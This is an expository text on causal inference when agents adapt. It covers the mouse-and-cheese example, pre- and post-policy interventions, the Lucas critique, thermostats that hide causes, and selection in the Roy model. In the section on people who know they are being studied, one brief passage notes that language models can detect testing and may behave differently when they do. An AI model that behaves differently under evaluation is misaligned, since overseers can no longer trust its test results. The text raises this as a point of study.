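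Recording the mouse's position X helps only partly. When the cheese moves, the true chain D → X → U and its reverse each have two changes. But when the ice changes from p = 0.75 to p = 0.25 and the mouse adapts, the true chain has two changes and the reversed chain has only one.

Methods based on compression face the same problem. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) explains that sparse shifts are appealing because a mechanism shared by several sources has to be compressed only once. For the adapting mouse, the true graph takes six probabilities to describe both sources, while the reversed graph takes five because P(U) is shared.

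Invariant causal prediction, a more cautious method, would miss the cause without reversing it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes how the method looks for sets of variables that predict a target in the same way in every source. It counts a variable as a cause only if the variable belongs to every such set. With U as the target, the empty set qualifies because P(U) is constant, so the method identifies no causes. It also requires the target's own mechanism to stay the same, and moving the cheese violates this.

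### Writing out the learning history

One objection is that the dependence comes from leaving variables out of the model. In the slot machine example, the arrow from the payout rule to the program's policy appeared only after we dropped the first round from the graph. If we put the earlier rounds back, past payouts influence later choices through ordinary arrows, and the program's rule for learning from payouts can stay the same when the payouts change.

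This can restore ICM completely, for example with a very simple mouse that repeats its last choice if it got the cheese and switches sides if it didn't. With q = 0.9, the mouse leaves the right side after 30% of its visits there and the left side after 70%, so it goes right 70% of the time in the long run. With q = 0.1, it goes right 30% of the time. In both cases it succeeds at a rate of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

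A researcher who doesn't know the order of these runs will make the same mistake as before, because P(D) and P(U | D) have changed but P(U) hasn't. A researcher who knows the order can estimate P(Dₜ | Dₜ₋₁, Uₜ₋₁), the rule for the next choice given the last choice and its result. This rule is the same wherever the cheese is. Only P(Uₜ | Dₜ) has changed, which is consistent with ICM.

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) makes a related argument about systems in which two variables influence each other and settle into an equilibrium. It treats the two equations as autonomous mechanisms, so replacing one changes the equilibrium but not the other equation. This is right for a thermostat with a fixed rule, but it doesn't cover a firm that rewrites its pricing formula because its customers have changed. The paper also takes independent noise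 terms to mean that the mechanisms are independent. The mouse example shows that this doesn't follow, because the mouse's slips on the ice and its occasional choices of the worse side can be independent draws even though its rule depends on the ice.

The objection holds for a model that includes everything the agent has learned from, but researchers rarely have such a model. A table of prices doesn't record the sales figures, rumours and past mistakes that led each firm to its pricing rule. Without that history, the dependence remains in the data, and researchers using tests like Reddy and Balasubramanian's may mistake it for hidden confounding.

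Including the mouse's full learning history in the model may not restore ICM, because someone may have chosen the learning rule to suit the world. For example, repeating a successful choice works badly if the cheese usually changes sides after the mouse finds it, so an engineer who knew this would build a mouse that switches sides after a success. The model would then also have to include how the engineer learned that the cheese usually changes sides.

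### Dependence without an agent present

Frozen systems raise a different problem, because their mechanisms can still depend on one another after adaptation has stopped. Suppose we train a program in each of many rooms, some with the cheese mostly on the right and others with it mostly on the left, and then freeze each program's policy. Across rooms, the policies still match the cheese's usual location. But if someone now moves the cheese in one room, the program there keeps following the same policy.

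The no-information condition of ICM therefore fails, because a program's policy contains information about where the cheese was during training, but the no-influence condition holds for any change made after training. A researcher who compares rooms will get the causal direction wrong, for the same reason as with the adapting mouse. If the researcher instead compares one room before and after the cheese moves, only P(U | D) changes, so the inferred direction is correct.

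The frozen program doesn't adapt, so dependence between mechanisms is poor evidence that anything will adapt to the next change. This is still consistent with the argument that agents create dependence, because the training process did adapt.

A mechanism can also depend on another without being anyone's policy. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximize predicted clicks. It predicts clicks using a model fitted to users' past behaviour, so if users reacted differently to what they were shown, the fitted model would be different too. An arrow therefore runs from the users' mechanism to the formula for predicted clicks, even though that formula is not a decision in the graph.

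Once we include this arrow, the system's policy responds, through the click model, to how its recommendations change people. An earlier analysis by Tom Everitt and others left the arrow out and concluded that such a system has no incentive to shift its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows.

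Mechanisms can also depend on one another without any agent adapting. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one that wants as few as possible. If a model includes each agent's utility as a variable, the two variables are linked logically rather than causally, and ICM fails because of how the modeller drew the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by defining utilities as functions of the model's variables instead.

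### A weaker assumption

ICM could perhaps be relaxed to allow for agents. Kenton and colleagues assume just that only the mechanisms of decisions can have incoming terminal arrows. A terminal arrow marks a response to something valued for its own sake. This assumption allows the mouse's rule to depend on the cheese, because the rule governs a decision. It also allows ruts in a road to make puddles respond to traffic, because that response serves no purpose. The formula for predicted clicks may depend on users for the same reason, since it would do so even if the prediction affected nothing else.

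The assumption is close to a definition, because Kenton and colleagues also use this kind of response to recognize a decision. If a thousand thermostats match their heaters and coolers, we can say either that the assumption has failed or that the thermostats record their designers' decisions. From this and their other assumptions, Kenton and colleagues prove that an experimenter who can change each mechanism separately can identify the agents in a system.

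Knowing which variable is the agent's decision is not enough for someone who has only records. Suppose a researcher knows that D is the mouse's decision and therefore ignores any change in the factor for D. The true graph still has one change, in P(U | D). The reversed graph now has none, because P(U) stays at 0.66, so the researcher still gets the direction wrong. An experimenter who could move the cheese while keeping the mouse's rule fixed would see the mouse's success rate fall to 0.34.

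## The effect of an intervention before and after the agent adapts

Moving the cheese greatly changes how often the mouse eats if the mouse's rule stays fixed, but makes no difference once the mouse has had time to learn. An experimenter could correctly report either result as the effect of moving the cheese. When an agent is present, "the effect of X" can mean the effect before the agent adapts or the effect after, so people who disagree about an effect may be talking about different quantities.

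### Two effects of one change

On the original ice (p = 0.75), the mouse succeeds 70% of the time if it takes the better side and 30% if it takes the worse one, whether the cheese is mostly on the right (q = 0.9) or mostly on the left (q = 0.1). Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left therefore lowers the mouse's success rate by 40 percentage points if it keeps going right, but doesn't change the rate if it learns to go left.

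To put this generally, let m be a mechanism and m′ its replacement. Let π be the policy that the agent adopted under m, and π′ the policy that it would adopt under m′. For an outcome U, the two effects are

post-policy effect = E[U | m′, π] − E[U | m, π]

pre-policy effect = E[U | m′, π′] − E[U | m, π]

The effects before and after the agent adapts are different estimands (quantities that a study sets out to estimate). The gap between them, E[U | m′, π′] − E[U | m′, π], is how much the agent gains by adapting, which is 0.40 for the mouse.

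The effect is the same before and after the agent adapts if the change gives it no reason to adopt a new policy, as when the cheese moves only from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6. Moving the cheese to q = 0.2 instead lowers the mouse's expected utility by 0.35 if its rule stays fixed and by 0.05 if it adapts. A lone agent that maximizes expected utility can never lose by adapting to a change it understands, because it could always have kept its old policy. This is not guaranteed when other agents also adapt.

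Hammond and colleagues give a procedure for each type of intervention. For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then works out what the agents will do. For a post-policy intervention, the analyst works out what the agents will do in the original game and then makes the change. They stress that the type depends on the agents' information, not on the order of events. If a government changes a tax a year before firms set their prices, but no firm hears of it, the intervention is still post-policy.

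The formula for do(D = d) replaces one mechanism and keeps the others, so it gives the post-policy effect. For a lasting change that agents can learn about, it gives the right answer only if none of them has reason to respond. Records can contain either effect. Comparing runs from just before and just after the cheese moves shows the post-policy effect, because the mouse has had no time to learn. The pre-policy effect appears in a comparison of rooms where the mice adapted long ago.

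### A lottery for university places

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of intervention with the game in which workers decide whether to go to university and a firm decides whom to hire. A job raises a worker's payoff by 5, while university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. Half of the workers are hard-working. As before, the firm benefits from hiring applicants it can't tell apart if more than a third of them are hard-working.

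The game has three kinds of equilibrium, situations in which neither side could gain by changing only its own policy. In the first, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. In the second, half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go, and the firm hires all graduates and four fifths of the others. In the third, everyone goes because the firm hires all graduates and would hire at most three fifths of people without degrees.

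Now a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree reveals nothing about temperament, and since half of the workers are hard-working, it hires everyone. The average worker then gets

5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25

This is Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention. Their post-policy example is a different change, which forces every worker to go to university, so their two results are not two effects of the same thing. But the lottery can be kept secret as well, and then the firm goes on treating degrees as it did before. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go to university, the average worker would get

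½ × (5 − 1.5) + ½ × (0.8 × 5) = 3.75

The same calculation for the other equilibria gives the table below.

| Who went to university before the lottery | Worker's average payoff before | After a secret lottery | After an announced lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.00 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half of the hard workers | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Everybody | 3.50 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 4.25 |

The ranges appear because an equilibrium does not determine how the firm would treat applicants it never meets, such as graduates when nobody goes to university.

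In the middle row, the lottery makes workers worse off by 0.25 if it is secret and better off by 0.25 if the firm knows about it. Somebody who used a small, unannounced trial to predict the effect of an announced national lottery would get the direction wrong. The effect also depends on the starting point, since an announced lottery helps workers if everybody went to university before and hurts them if nobody did.

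Records can show which equilibrium prevailed before an intervention, but they may not show which will follow. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) consider a version in which every worker becomes hard-working and everyone knows it. There is still an equilibrium in which all workers go to university and get 4 each, and another in which none go and they get 5 each. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, unless the researcher has reason to choose among them.

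Regulators usually need the pre-policy effect. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new customers less than existing ones. Holding the insurers' pricing rules fixed would make no sense, because the ban forbids those rules. In the model, two insurers charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. Afterwards, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because 28% of customers never switch and attracting new ones with low prices is no longer profitable. The average customer loses about £29, whereas the regulator expected customers to be better off on average.

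That figure deserves little trust, because the prices behind it are not an equilibrium. For the more active customers, switching takes time and trouble worth £38, so those who start with the more expensive insurer would bear a total of £288 whether they stayed or left. Whichever insurer they didn't choose could win them by cutting its price by £1, and would profit from doing so. The example shows more convincingly that the effect of the ban depends on how insurers reset their prices, which no record from before the ban contains.

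### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of changes in taxes, spending and the money supply. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that simulations with these models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the actual effects of alternative policies.

He wrote the standard model in the form

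yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x the government's policy, ε a random shock and θ a list of numbers that economists estimate from data. Those numbers summarize how people save, invest and set prices. To compare policies, economists fed different values of x into the model and kept θ the same. But people choose how to save and set prices partly in view of what they expect the government to do. A new policy gives them reason to choose differently, and θ changes. In a mechanised graph, arrows would run from the government's rule to the rules that people follow. The simulations calculated a post-policy effect for governments that wanted to know the pre-policy one.

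Consumption is the easiest example, according to Lucas. Suppose that households spend 90% of their permanent income, roughly the income they can count on in the long run, and that their actual income also includes some passing good or bad luck. If lasting differences account for 80% of the variance of income, the slope of spending on income in the records will be

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Households that know a tax rebate is a one-off will save most of it, because it hardly changes the income they can count on. An economist who assumed that households always spend 72 pence of every extra pound would therefore overestimate how much of the rebate they will spend.

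The most disputed case was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces the critique to an earlier argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who held that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect the inflation. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheap and firms hire more of it. If workers see the inflation coming, they ask for higher wages and the advantage is gone. A simple version, in percentages, is

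unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that inflation has varied at random around 2% for many years and that everyone expects 2%. The records will then fit the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

very well. A government that wants unemployment of 3% reads off the line that it needs inflation of 6%. In the first year this works, because people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with the inflation. Four more points of inflation lower unemployment by two points if expectations stay fixed, and by nothing if they adapt.

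*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that US inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974 and unemployment reached 9% in 1975. The Phillips curve had fitted the data well until the end of the 1960s, but it did not allow for high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but he denied that this was evidence for their predictions about new policies. Forecasters kept repairing the models by ignoring data from before 1947, re-estimating the equations often, and shifting the constants when recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. Since people mostly adapt their rules slowly, these repairs can keep a model accurate for a while, but they don't help predict the results of an untried policy. The same warning applies to any model of agents that researchers have tested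 only on how well it predicts more data of the same kind.

Lucas credited Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight with most of the idea. Goutsmedt and colleagues find another forerunner in the "autonomy" that the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch looked for in economic relationships. A relationship is autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system, which is close to what ICM assumes of every mechanism.

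### Replies to Lucas

Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that Lucas's paper can be read both as advice on how to build models and as an explanation of the 1970s, and that the economists he criticised replied to both. These economists objected to his preferred remedy for the models, rational expectations, which is the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. Lawrence Klein, whose work was one of Lucas's main targets, wanted to study how people actually form expectations. Klein, Alan Blinder and Otto Eckstein also doubted that changes in behaviour had caused the decade's combination of high inflation and high unemployment. They tested whether new policies had changed behaviour and generally looked for other causes.

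A broader version of this reply is that the critique is right in principle but often makes little measurable difference. This can be true, because people may already have a rule that covers a policy within the range of past experience. The mouse does not change its rule when the cheese moves from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6, and few households will rethink how they save because a central bank has raised interest rates by a quarter of a point. But finding no change in behaviour is weak evidence if the policy changed little or people had little time to learn, and statistical tests of the critique have their own difficulties. Even good evidence that people didn't respond to small changes would be a poor reason to expect them not to respond to a large one.

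The reply that most influenced later economics was to estimate preferences (what people want) and technology (what they can produce) instead of the rules of behaviour that result from them. For the mouse, this means estimating how slippery the ice is and assuming that the mouse wants the cheese, instead of recording how often it goes right. An economist can then calculate the best rule for a position of the cheese that the mouse has never faced. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote the economist Michael Woodford, who gives the critique as one of two reasons for building models in this way.

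In effect, the programme is a search for deeper mechanisms that do satisfy ICM, but it may not have found them. Many of these models assume, for example, that a fixed share of firms get the chance to change their prices in each period. If inflation rose from 2% to 20%, firms would surely not wait their turn, so the supposedly fixed share would change with policy just as θ did. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that economists constantly criticize this assumption, and similar ones about long-term wage contracts, for this reason. They also note that the French Treasury was using one model of the new type alongside another without explicit foundations in individual choice. This seems sensible if the older kind is used for small, familiar changes. The newer kind can also be used for larger or unfamiliar changes, but only if its account of how people choose is right, and Klein objected that nobody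 had checked this.

Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports another reply, in which Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argue that Lucas's critique also applies to the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent. Governments are agents too. If a government chooses its policy in response to the economy, people who understand this will have expected the policy to change, at least with some probability, and their earlier behaviour will already reflect that expectation. An economist can't then treat the change as a surprise from outside the system and also assume that everyone's expectations are correct. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choices as well, and keeping forecasts separate from counterfactuals.

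The university lottery shows this difference. In no equilibrium of the job-market game do workers go to university at random, so we could not forecast what happens when they do from any amount of observation. If we treat the lottery as an intervention from outside the game, the question has a definite answer, 4.25. To forecast the outcome, we would also need to know why anyone would introduce the lottery.

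### What the agent has to know

Adaptation depends on what the agent believes has changed, which may differ from what has changed. For the mouse, there are four cases.

| | Mouse expects the cheese on the right | Mouse expects the cheese on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese mostly on the right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese mostly on the left | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Starting from the top left, the step down is the post-policy effect, the diagonal step is the pre-policy effect, and the step to the right is the effect of false news. If the mouse wrongly comes to believe that the cheese has moved, it loses 0.40 even though neither the ice nor the cheese has changed.

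When there are several agents, some may know about an intervention while others don't. Hammond and colleagues treated interventions as visible to everyone or to no one, and Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to the cases in between. They prove that any such case breaks down into a sequence of simple interventions, with each agent choosing its policy at the point in the sequence that matches what it knows. One of their examples is a game in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

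| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top gives the leader a higher payoff than bottom, whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to bottom. If the follower knows this, the follower chooses right and the leader's payoff rises to 3. If the commitment is secret, the follower still chooses left and the leader's payoff falls to 1. (Mishra and colleagues report a payoff of 2 for the secret case, but the payoffs they list imply 1.)

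Partial knowledge can also make a kinder rule do harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both betray the other. If only one betrays, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Both do best to betray, for a total of four years. Mishra and colleagues imagine a new rule under which both go free if both stay silent, but only one prisoner, Alice, hears about it. She now sees a reason to stay silent, provided that the other prisoner, Bob, does the same. If she decides by tossing a coin, while Bob betrays her as before, the expected total is

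½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years

The extra half-year comes from Alice's mistaken belief that Bob knows what she knows.

Learning also takes time, so an estimate may fall anywhere between the two effects. If the mouse needs 20 runs to discover that the cheese has moved, its average loss per run will be 0.40 over those 20 runs, 0.08 over the first 100 and 0.008 over the first 1,000. In the inflation example, if expectations close half of the remaining gap each year, unemployment will be 3%, 4%, 4.5% and 4.75% in the first four years of the new policy. Unless a researcher says how long the agents had to learn, readers can't tell which effect the estimate refers to. If a program's policy is frozen, every intervention is post-policy until somebody retrains the program.

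### People who know they are being studied

Medical trials deal with the same problem by not telling patients whether they are taking a drug or a placebo. The patients can't adjust their habits to the treatment, so the trial estimates the drug's effect with those habits held fixed. In ordinary use, patients know what they are taking, and someone on an effective cholesterol drug may feel free to eat more butter. The drug will then lower cholesterol by less than it did in the trial. A scientist who asks whether the drug works wants the trial's estimate, but a health service deciding whether to pay for it probably wants to know the effect in ordinary use.

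People who don't know which treatment they are getting can still know that they are being studied. They may work harder, eat better or follow instructions more closely as a result, which psychologists often call the Hawthorne effect. Random assignment corrects for this only if being watched shifts the outcomes of both groups by the same amount. Suppose that a hospital puts up signs to remind doctors to wash their hands. When observers are present, the signs raise the rate of hand-washing from 80% to 85%. When nobody is watching, they raise it from 40% to 60%. Even a perfectly randomized study with visible observers will find an effect of 5 percentage points, although the effect without observers is 20 points.

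Recent evidence suggests that language models, too, can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results may be a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

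## How successful control hides a cause

An agent can also hide an effect while keeping to a single policy. In a house with a good thermostat, the heating runs a lot on cold days and very little on mild ones, and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. Anyone who compared the heating's output with the indoor temperature would find almost no relation, and might conclude that the heating has no effect on it. A thermostat in ordinary use is not an agent under the adaptation definition, but the argument applies to any rule that holds an outcome steady.

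### The arithmetic of a good thermostat

Let Y be the indoor temperature, A the heat that the controller adds, and W the disturbance, meaning whatever the weather does to the temperature. As deviations from their averages, they satisfy

Y = A + W

so one extra unit of heat raises the temperature by one unit. The controller reads W with an error E and sets A = −(W + E). Substituting this into the first equation gives

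Y = −E

The weather has dropped out, and the only variation left in the temperature comes from the sensor's mistakes. Suppose that W has variance 1, that E has variance 0.01, and that the two are independent. A researcher who regresses Y on A will then find

slope = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.01

correlation = 0.01 / (√1.01 × √0.01) ≈ 0.10

The slope is about a hundredth of the true effect. Even this small signal exists only because the sensor sometimes reads too cold, so that the house gets too much heat. With perfect sensing, Y never moves and the slope is zero. (The correlation is then undefined, strictly speaking, but it is zero if the temperature also varies for some reason that the controller can't detect.)

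This controller slightly overreacts, because part of each reading is error. If it sets A = −k(W + E) instead, the variance of Y is

(1 − k)² + 0.01k²

which is smallest at k = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. At that value the correlation between A and Y is exactly zero, although the sensor is no better than before. This is no accident. If the action and the outcome were still correlated, the controller could steady the temperature further by responding a little more or a little less to its readings. A controller that has made the best linear use of its readings therefore leaves no correlation at all.

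### Friedman's thermostat

Economists encountered this problem when studying money. In a history of Milton Friedman's views, Nelson (2007) traces the point to the British economist Alan Walters, who wrote in 1966 that if a monetary authority perfectly stabilized income growth, money growth would vary but income growth would not. Friedman at first showed little interest because he thought attempts at stabilization had mostly made matters worse. By 2000 the American economy had become much steadier, and he had changed his mind.

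Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a fairly good one. He used the identity MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V the speed at which it circulates, P the price level and y output. It implies that money growth plus velocity growth roughly equals inflation plus output growth. To keep inflation plus output growth at 5% a year, for example, money must grow by 3.2% when velocity rises by 1.8%, and by 7.5% when velocity falls by 2.5%. According to Friedman, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, actually held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, and raised it to 7.5% when velocity fell, and inflation stayed low throughout. Someone looking only at money and prices would see money growth more than double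 with little change in inflation.

Friedman used the analogy to praise the bank, and it doesn't prove that money was controlling prices. As Nelson notes, a weak correlation could also mean that the relation between money and the economy was itself changing. The same doubt applies to Canada's Phillips curve, which looks much flatter after twenty years of inflation targeting, according to the blog post *A hand on the thermostat*. A central bank that keeps inflation at 2% will flatten any graph of inflation against another variable, but the curve would also flatten if unemployment had come to matter less for prices. The post suggests looking at a period when policymakers had other goals, but people's expectations would have been different then too, so the Lucas critique applies.

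### A controller that does not see the disturbance

The controller in the first example measured the weather. Most real thermostats measure only the room, and one might hope that this leaves more of a trace. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind, whose output O changes at a rate proportional to the error:

dO/dt = k(R − P),  P = O + D

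Here P is the controlled quantity, R is its target and D is the disturbance. In a 1,000-second run with R fixed at 0, k at 100 and a slowly varying D, P had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with D. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these runs. The correlation between D and the output was −0.999, although D can affect the output only through P, which had almost no correlation with either.

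Calculus explains the first of these figures. Since R = 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O, and

∫ O (dO/dt) dt = ½(O²_end − O²_start)

The right-hand side stays bounded however long the run lasts, so the average product of O and its rate of change shrinks to zero. Neither more data nor a small change to k will restore the correlation.

### What a researcher would infer

Many causal discovery methods rely on faithfulness to infer a causal graph from data. They remove the link between any two variables that look independent, sometimes after adjusting for others, and then orient the remaining links to fit the pattern of independence.

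The true graph for the house has three arrows, W → A, W → Y and A → Y. Even with unlimited data, such a method would not return this graph or anything close to it.

| | Controller responds fully (k = 1) | Controller is tuned to its sensor (k ≈ 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of W and A | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| Correlation of A and Y | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correlation of W and Y | 0 | 0.10 |
| Graph that fits under faithfulness | W → A ← Y | A → W ← Y |

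From the first column, the researcher would conclude that the indoor temperature affects the heating but not the reverse, and that the weather has no effect indoors. From the second, the researcher would conclude that the heating and the indoor temperature both cause the weather. Most people would reject the second graph, but a biologist who got the same graph for three unfamiliar proteins might not. With only 100 records, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a correlation of 0.10 about five times in six, and the indoor temperature would then appear unconnected to anything.

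An analyst cannot detect the error from the data, because each wrong graph accounts for all the independences. Kennaway reports the same result in his simulations, where the data are always faithful to some graph but never to the real one.

### The probability-zero defence

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave the standard defence of faithfulness in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. In the house, the weather's total effect on the temperature is c + ab, where c is its direct effect, b its effect on the heating and a the heating's effect on the temperature. The total effect is zero only if c = −ab. The triples (a, b, c) that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume, so if the three numbers are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy it is zero. Researchers still rely on this argument. For example, *Causality for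 VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) cites it to support faithfulness for a class of time-series models.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption about random draws is doubtful wherever something is under control. The philosopher Holly Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares the cancelling values to rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose numbers at random. Similarly, a random draw of the thermostat's k would almost surely miss the value that removes a correlation, but an engineer trying to steady the temperature will adjust k towards that value.

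Evolution can tune a control system as an engineer does. Andersen describes sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of ions steady, so salinity inside the cell is independent of salinity outside it over the range the slugs normally meet. Slugs with poorly matched pumps would have died, so the values in surviving slugs cluster where, under the random-draw argument, they should almost never fall. Biologists did not mistake this independence for the absence of a causal link, because they already knew that salt affects slugs.

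Slightly imperfect control can still hide a cause, because the correlation it leaves may be too small to detect. A defender of faithfulness can argue that no real balance is exact. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) points out that if a controller responds to 0.999 of the outside temperature instead of all of it, the effects don't cancel exactly and the usual methods work. They do work with unlimited data, but in the house the correlation between weather and indoor temperature would be only 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 78,000 independent daily readings, or more than 200 years of data. Andersen argues that such near-violations of faithfulness cause the same trouble as exact ones, since a researcher would already have to know the causal structure to design the test that exposes them.

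Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, thinks the defence fails for a different reason, namely that most controlled systems don't contain two cancelling paths. His example is the Watt governor, which closes a steam engine's throttle as the engine speeds up. A brief extra load slows the engine, the governor lets in more steam, and the speed returns to normal. Each moment's speed affects the next, yet knowing the load at the start doesn't help us predict the speed much later. If a system undoes half of any deviation at each step, a thousandth is left after ten steps, and if it undoes 40%, about six thousandths is left. The deviation fades without any fine balance, so showing that fine balances are improbable doesn't support the defence.

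Weinberger doesn't regard this as a threat to causal inference, provided that researchers use a model suited to their time scale. On his view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat doesn't cause the room's temperature in the long run. That seems right about the oven, but it helps less if we want to know what the heating does, because the house would be cold all winter without it.

A cause may be hidden even without a controller. *When Dependence Disappears* describes an ecosystem in which the effect of predators on prey growth changes sign between two phases. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the combined records may show almost no relation between predators and prey growth.

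### Getting the effect back

If the records include the weather, the researcher can regress Y on both A and W. Among days with the same weather, the heating differs only because of the sensor's errors, and each extra unit of heating raises the temperature by one unit. The estimated effect is therefore 1, the result that *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* derives for its own thermostat.

This works only if the researcher records nearly everything to which the controller responds. Suppose that the table captures 90% of the variance of W, while the controller also responds to the other 10%. The estimated effect is then

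0.01 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

Even at 99%, the estimate is only 0.5. Good control also makes the estimate imprecise, because the heating varies little between days with the same weather. If the temperature varies for other reasons with variance 1, a researcher who has recorded all of W still needs about 10,000 days to reduce the standard error to 0.1. If the heating varied at random with variance 1, 100 days would be enough.

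Randomizing the action solves both problems. If someone disconnects the thermostat and sets the heat at random, A no longer depends on W, and the regression of Y on A gives a slope of 1. A less disruptive method is to leave the thermostat connected and add a small random amount N to the heat. If N has a variance of 0.04, the slope of Y on A is still only about 0.05, but the slope of Y on N is 1, so the experimenter must record N. Accidental disturbances to the heating that the controller does not detect, such as fluctuations in the gas supply, can serve the same purpose.

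A controller that measures the room's temperature will offset the nudge, unless the experimenter takes the reading before the controller can respond. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. An experimenter who tries to force the temperature itself to a new value will either overpower the controller, and so study it outside its normal operation, or add another disturbance for it to cancel.

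Recent work on causal discovery has moved in the same direction. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) show that hard interventions can identify causal structure under a weaker assumption that allows cancellations, and argue that evidence from interventions should take precedence over tests of independence. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes quantitative assumptions for cases where exact tests of independence would fail. In the house, such an assumption would have to allow the correlation to be zero even when the effect is as large as the weather's.

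Tests of how well existing methods handle this problem are less advanced. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of simulated time series, weakens the dependence between a cause and its effect in five steps by adjusting the coefficients on a second path. This tests how well methods tolerate cancellation, but the benchmark has no controller that keeps producing it. Kennaway described his study as theoretical and left open how much control distorts the analysis of gene-expression data and brain scans. It is well established that control can mislead these methods, but there is much less evidence on how often it has.

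### One policy is enough

All of this can happen while ICM holds. The house has three mechanisms, P(W), P(A | W) and P(Y | A, W). A harsher winter changes the first but not the other two, as ICM requires, and with k = 1 the weather and the indoor temperature remain uncorrelated. Conversely, if doctors prescribe less of a medicine when it becomes stronger, ICM fails, but dose and recovery may still be closely correlated in their records.

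Because the failures are separate, a method based on ICM can succeed where one based on faithfulness fails. Suppose two houses differ only in the quality of their sensors, both controllers use k = 1, and both indoor temperatures have some random variation of their own. Only P(A | W) differs between the houses in the true graph, whereas both P(Y) and P(A | W, Y) differ in the false graph W → A ← Y. Perry and colleagues' method of counting changes therefore selects the true graph. But if the houses differ in the strength of their heaters, and an engineer has matched each thermostat to its heater, the method fails in the same way as it did with the adapting mouse.

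## Choice and mutual influence in records of people

In records of people, unlike in a house with one thermostat, each person is a decision-maker, and many of them respond to one another. Such records violate ICM when people change their decision rules because something else in the system has changed. Many of the problems in these records, however, are ordinary confounding or interference, which would occur even if everyone always followed a fixed rule.

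### Choosing what pays

Suppose that a training course would raise the hourly pay of half the population by £2 and lower that of the other half by £1, and that everybody would earn the same without it. If people know which half they belong to, only the gainers take the course. They then earn £2 more than the others, although the average effect of the course is

½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5

Economists call this kind of sorting the Roy model, after A. D. Roy, who in 1951 described workers choosing between hunting and fishing. It violates the assumption of unconfoundedness, because what people would earn after the course differs between those who take it and those who don't. The £2 is still the effect on those who took it. But if, without the course, the gainers would have earned £3 less than the others, they still earn £1 less than the others after taking it, and the course looks harmful even though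 it helped everybody who took it.

An experimenter can measure the effect on the gainers by offering the course to a random half of the population and excluding the rest. Average pay will be £1 higher among those who receive the offer, and since half of them accept, the effect on those who accept is £2. This experiment can't measure the average effect on everybody, because the people who would lose decline the offer. A government that wants to make the course compulsory needs that average, though one that plans to keep it voluntary may not.

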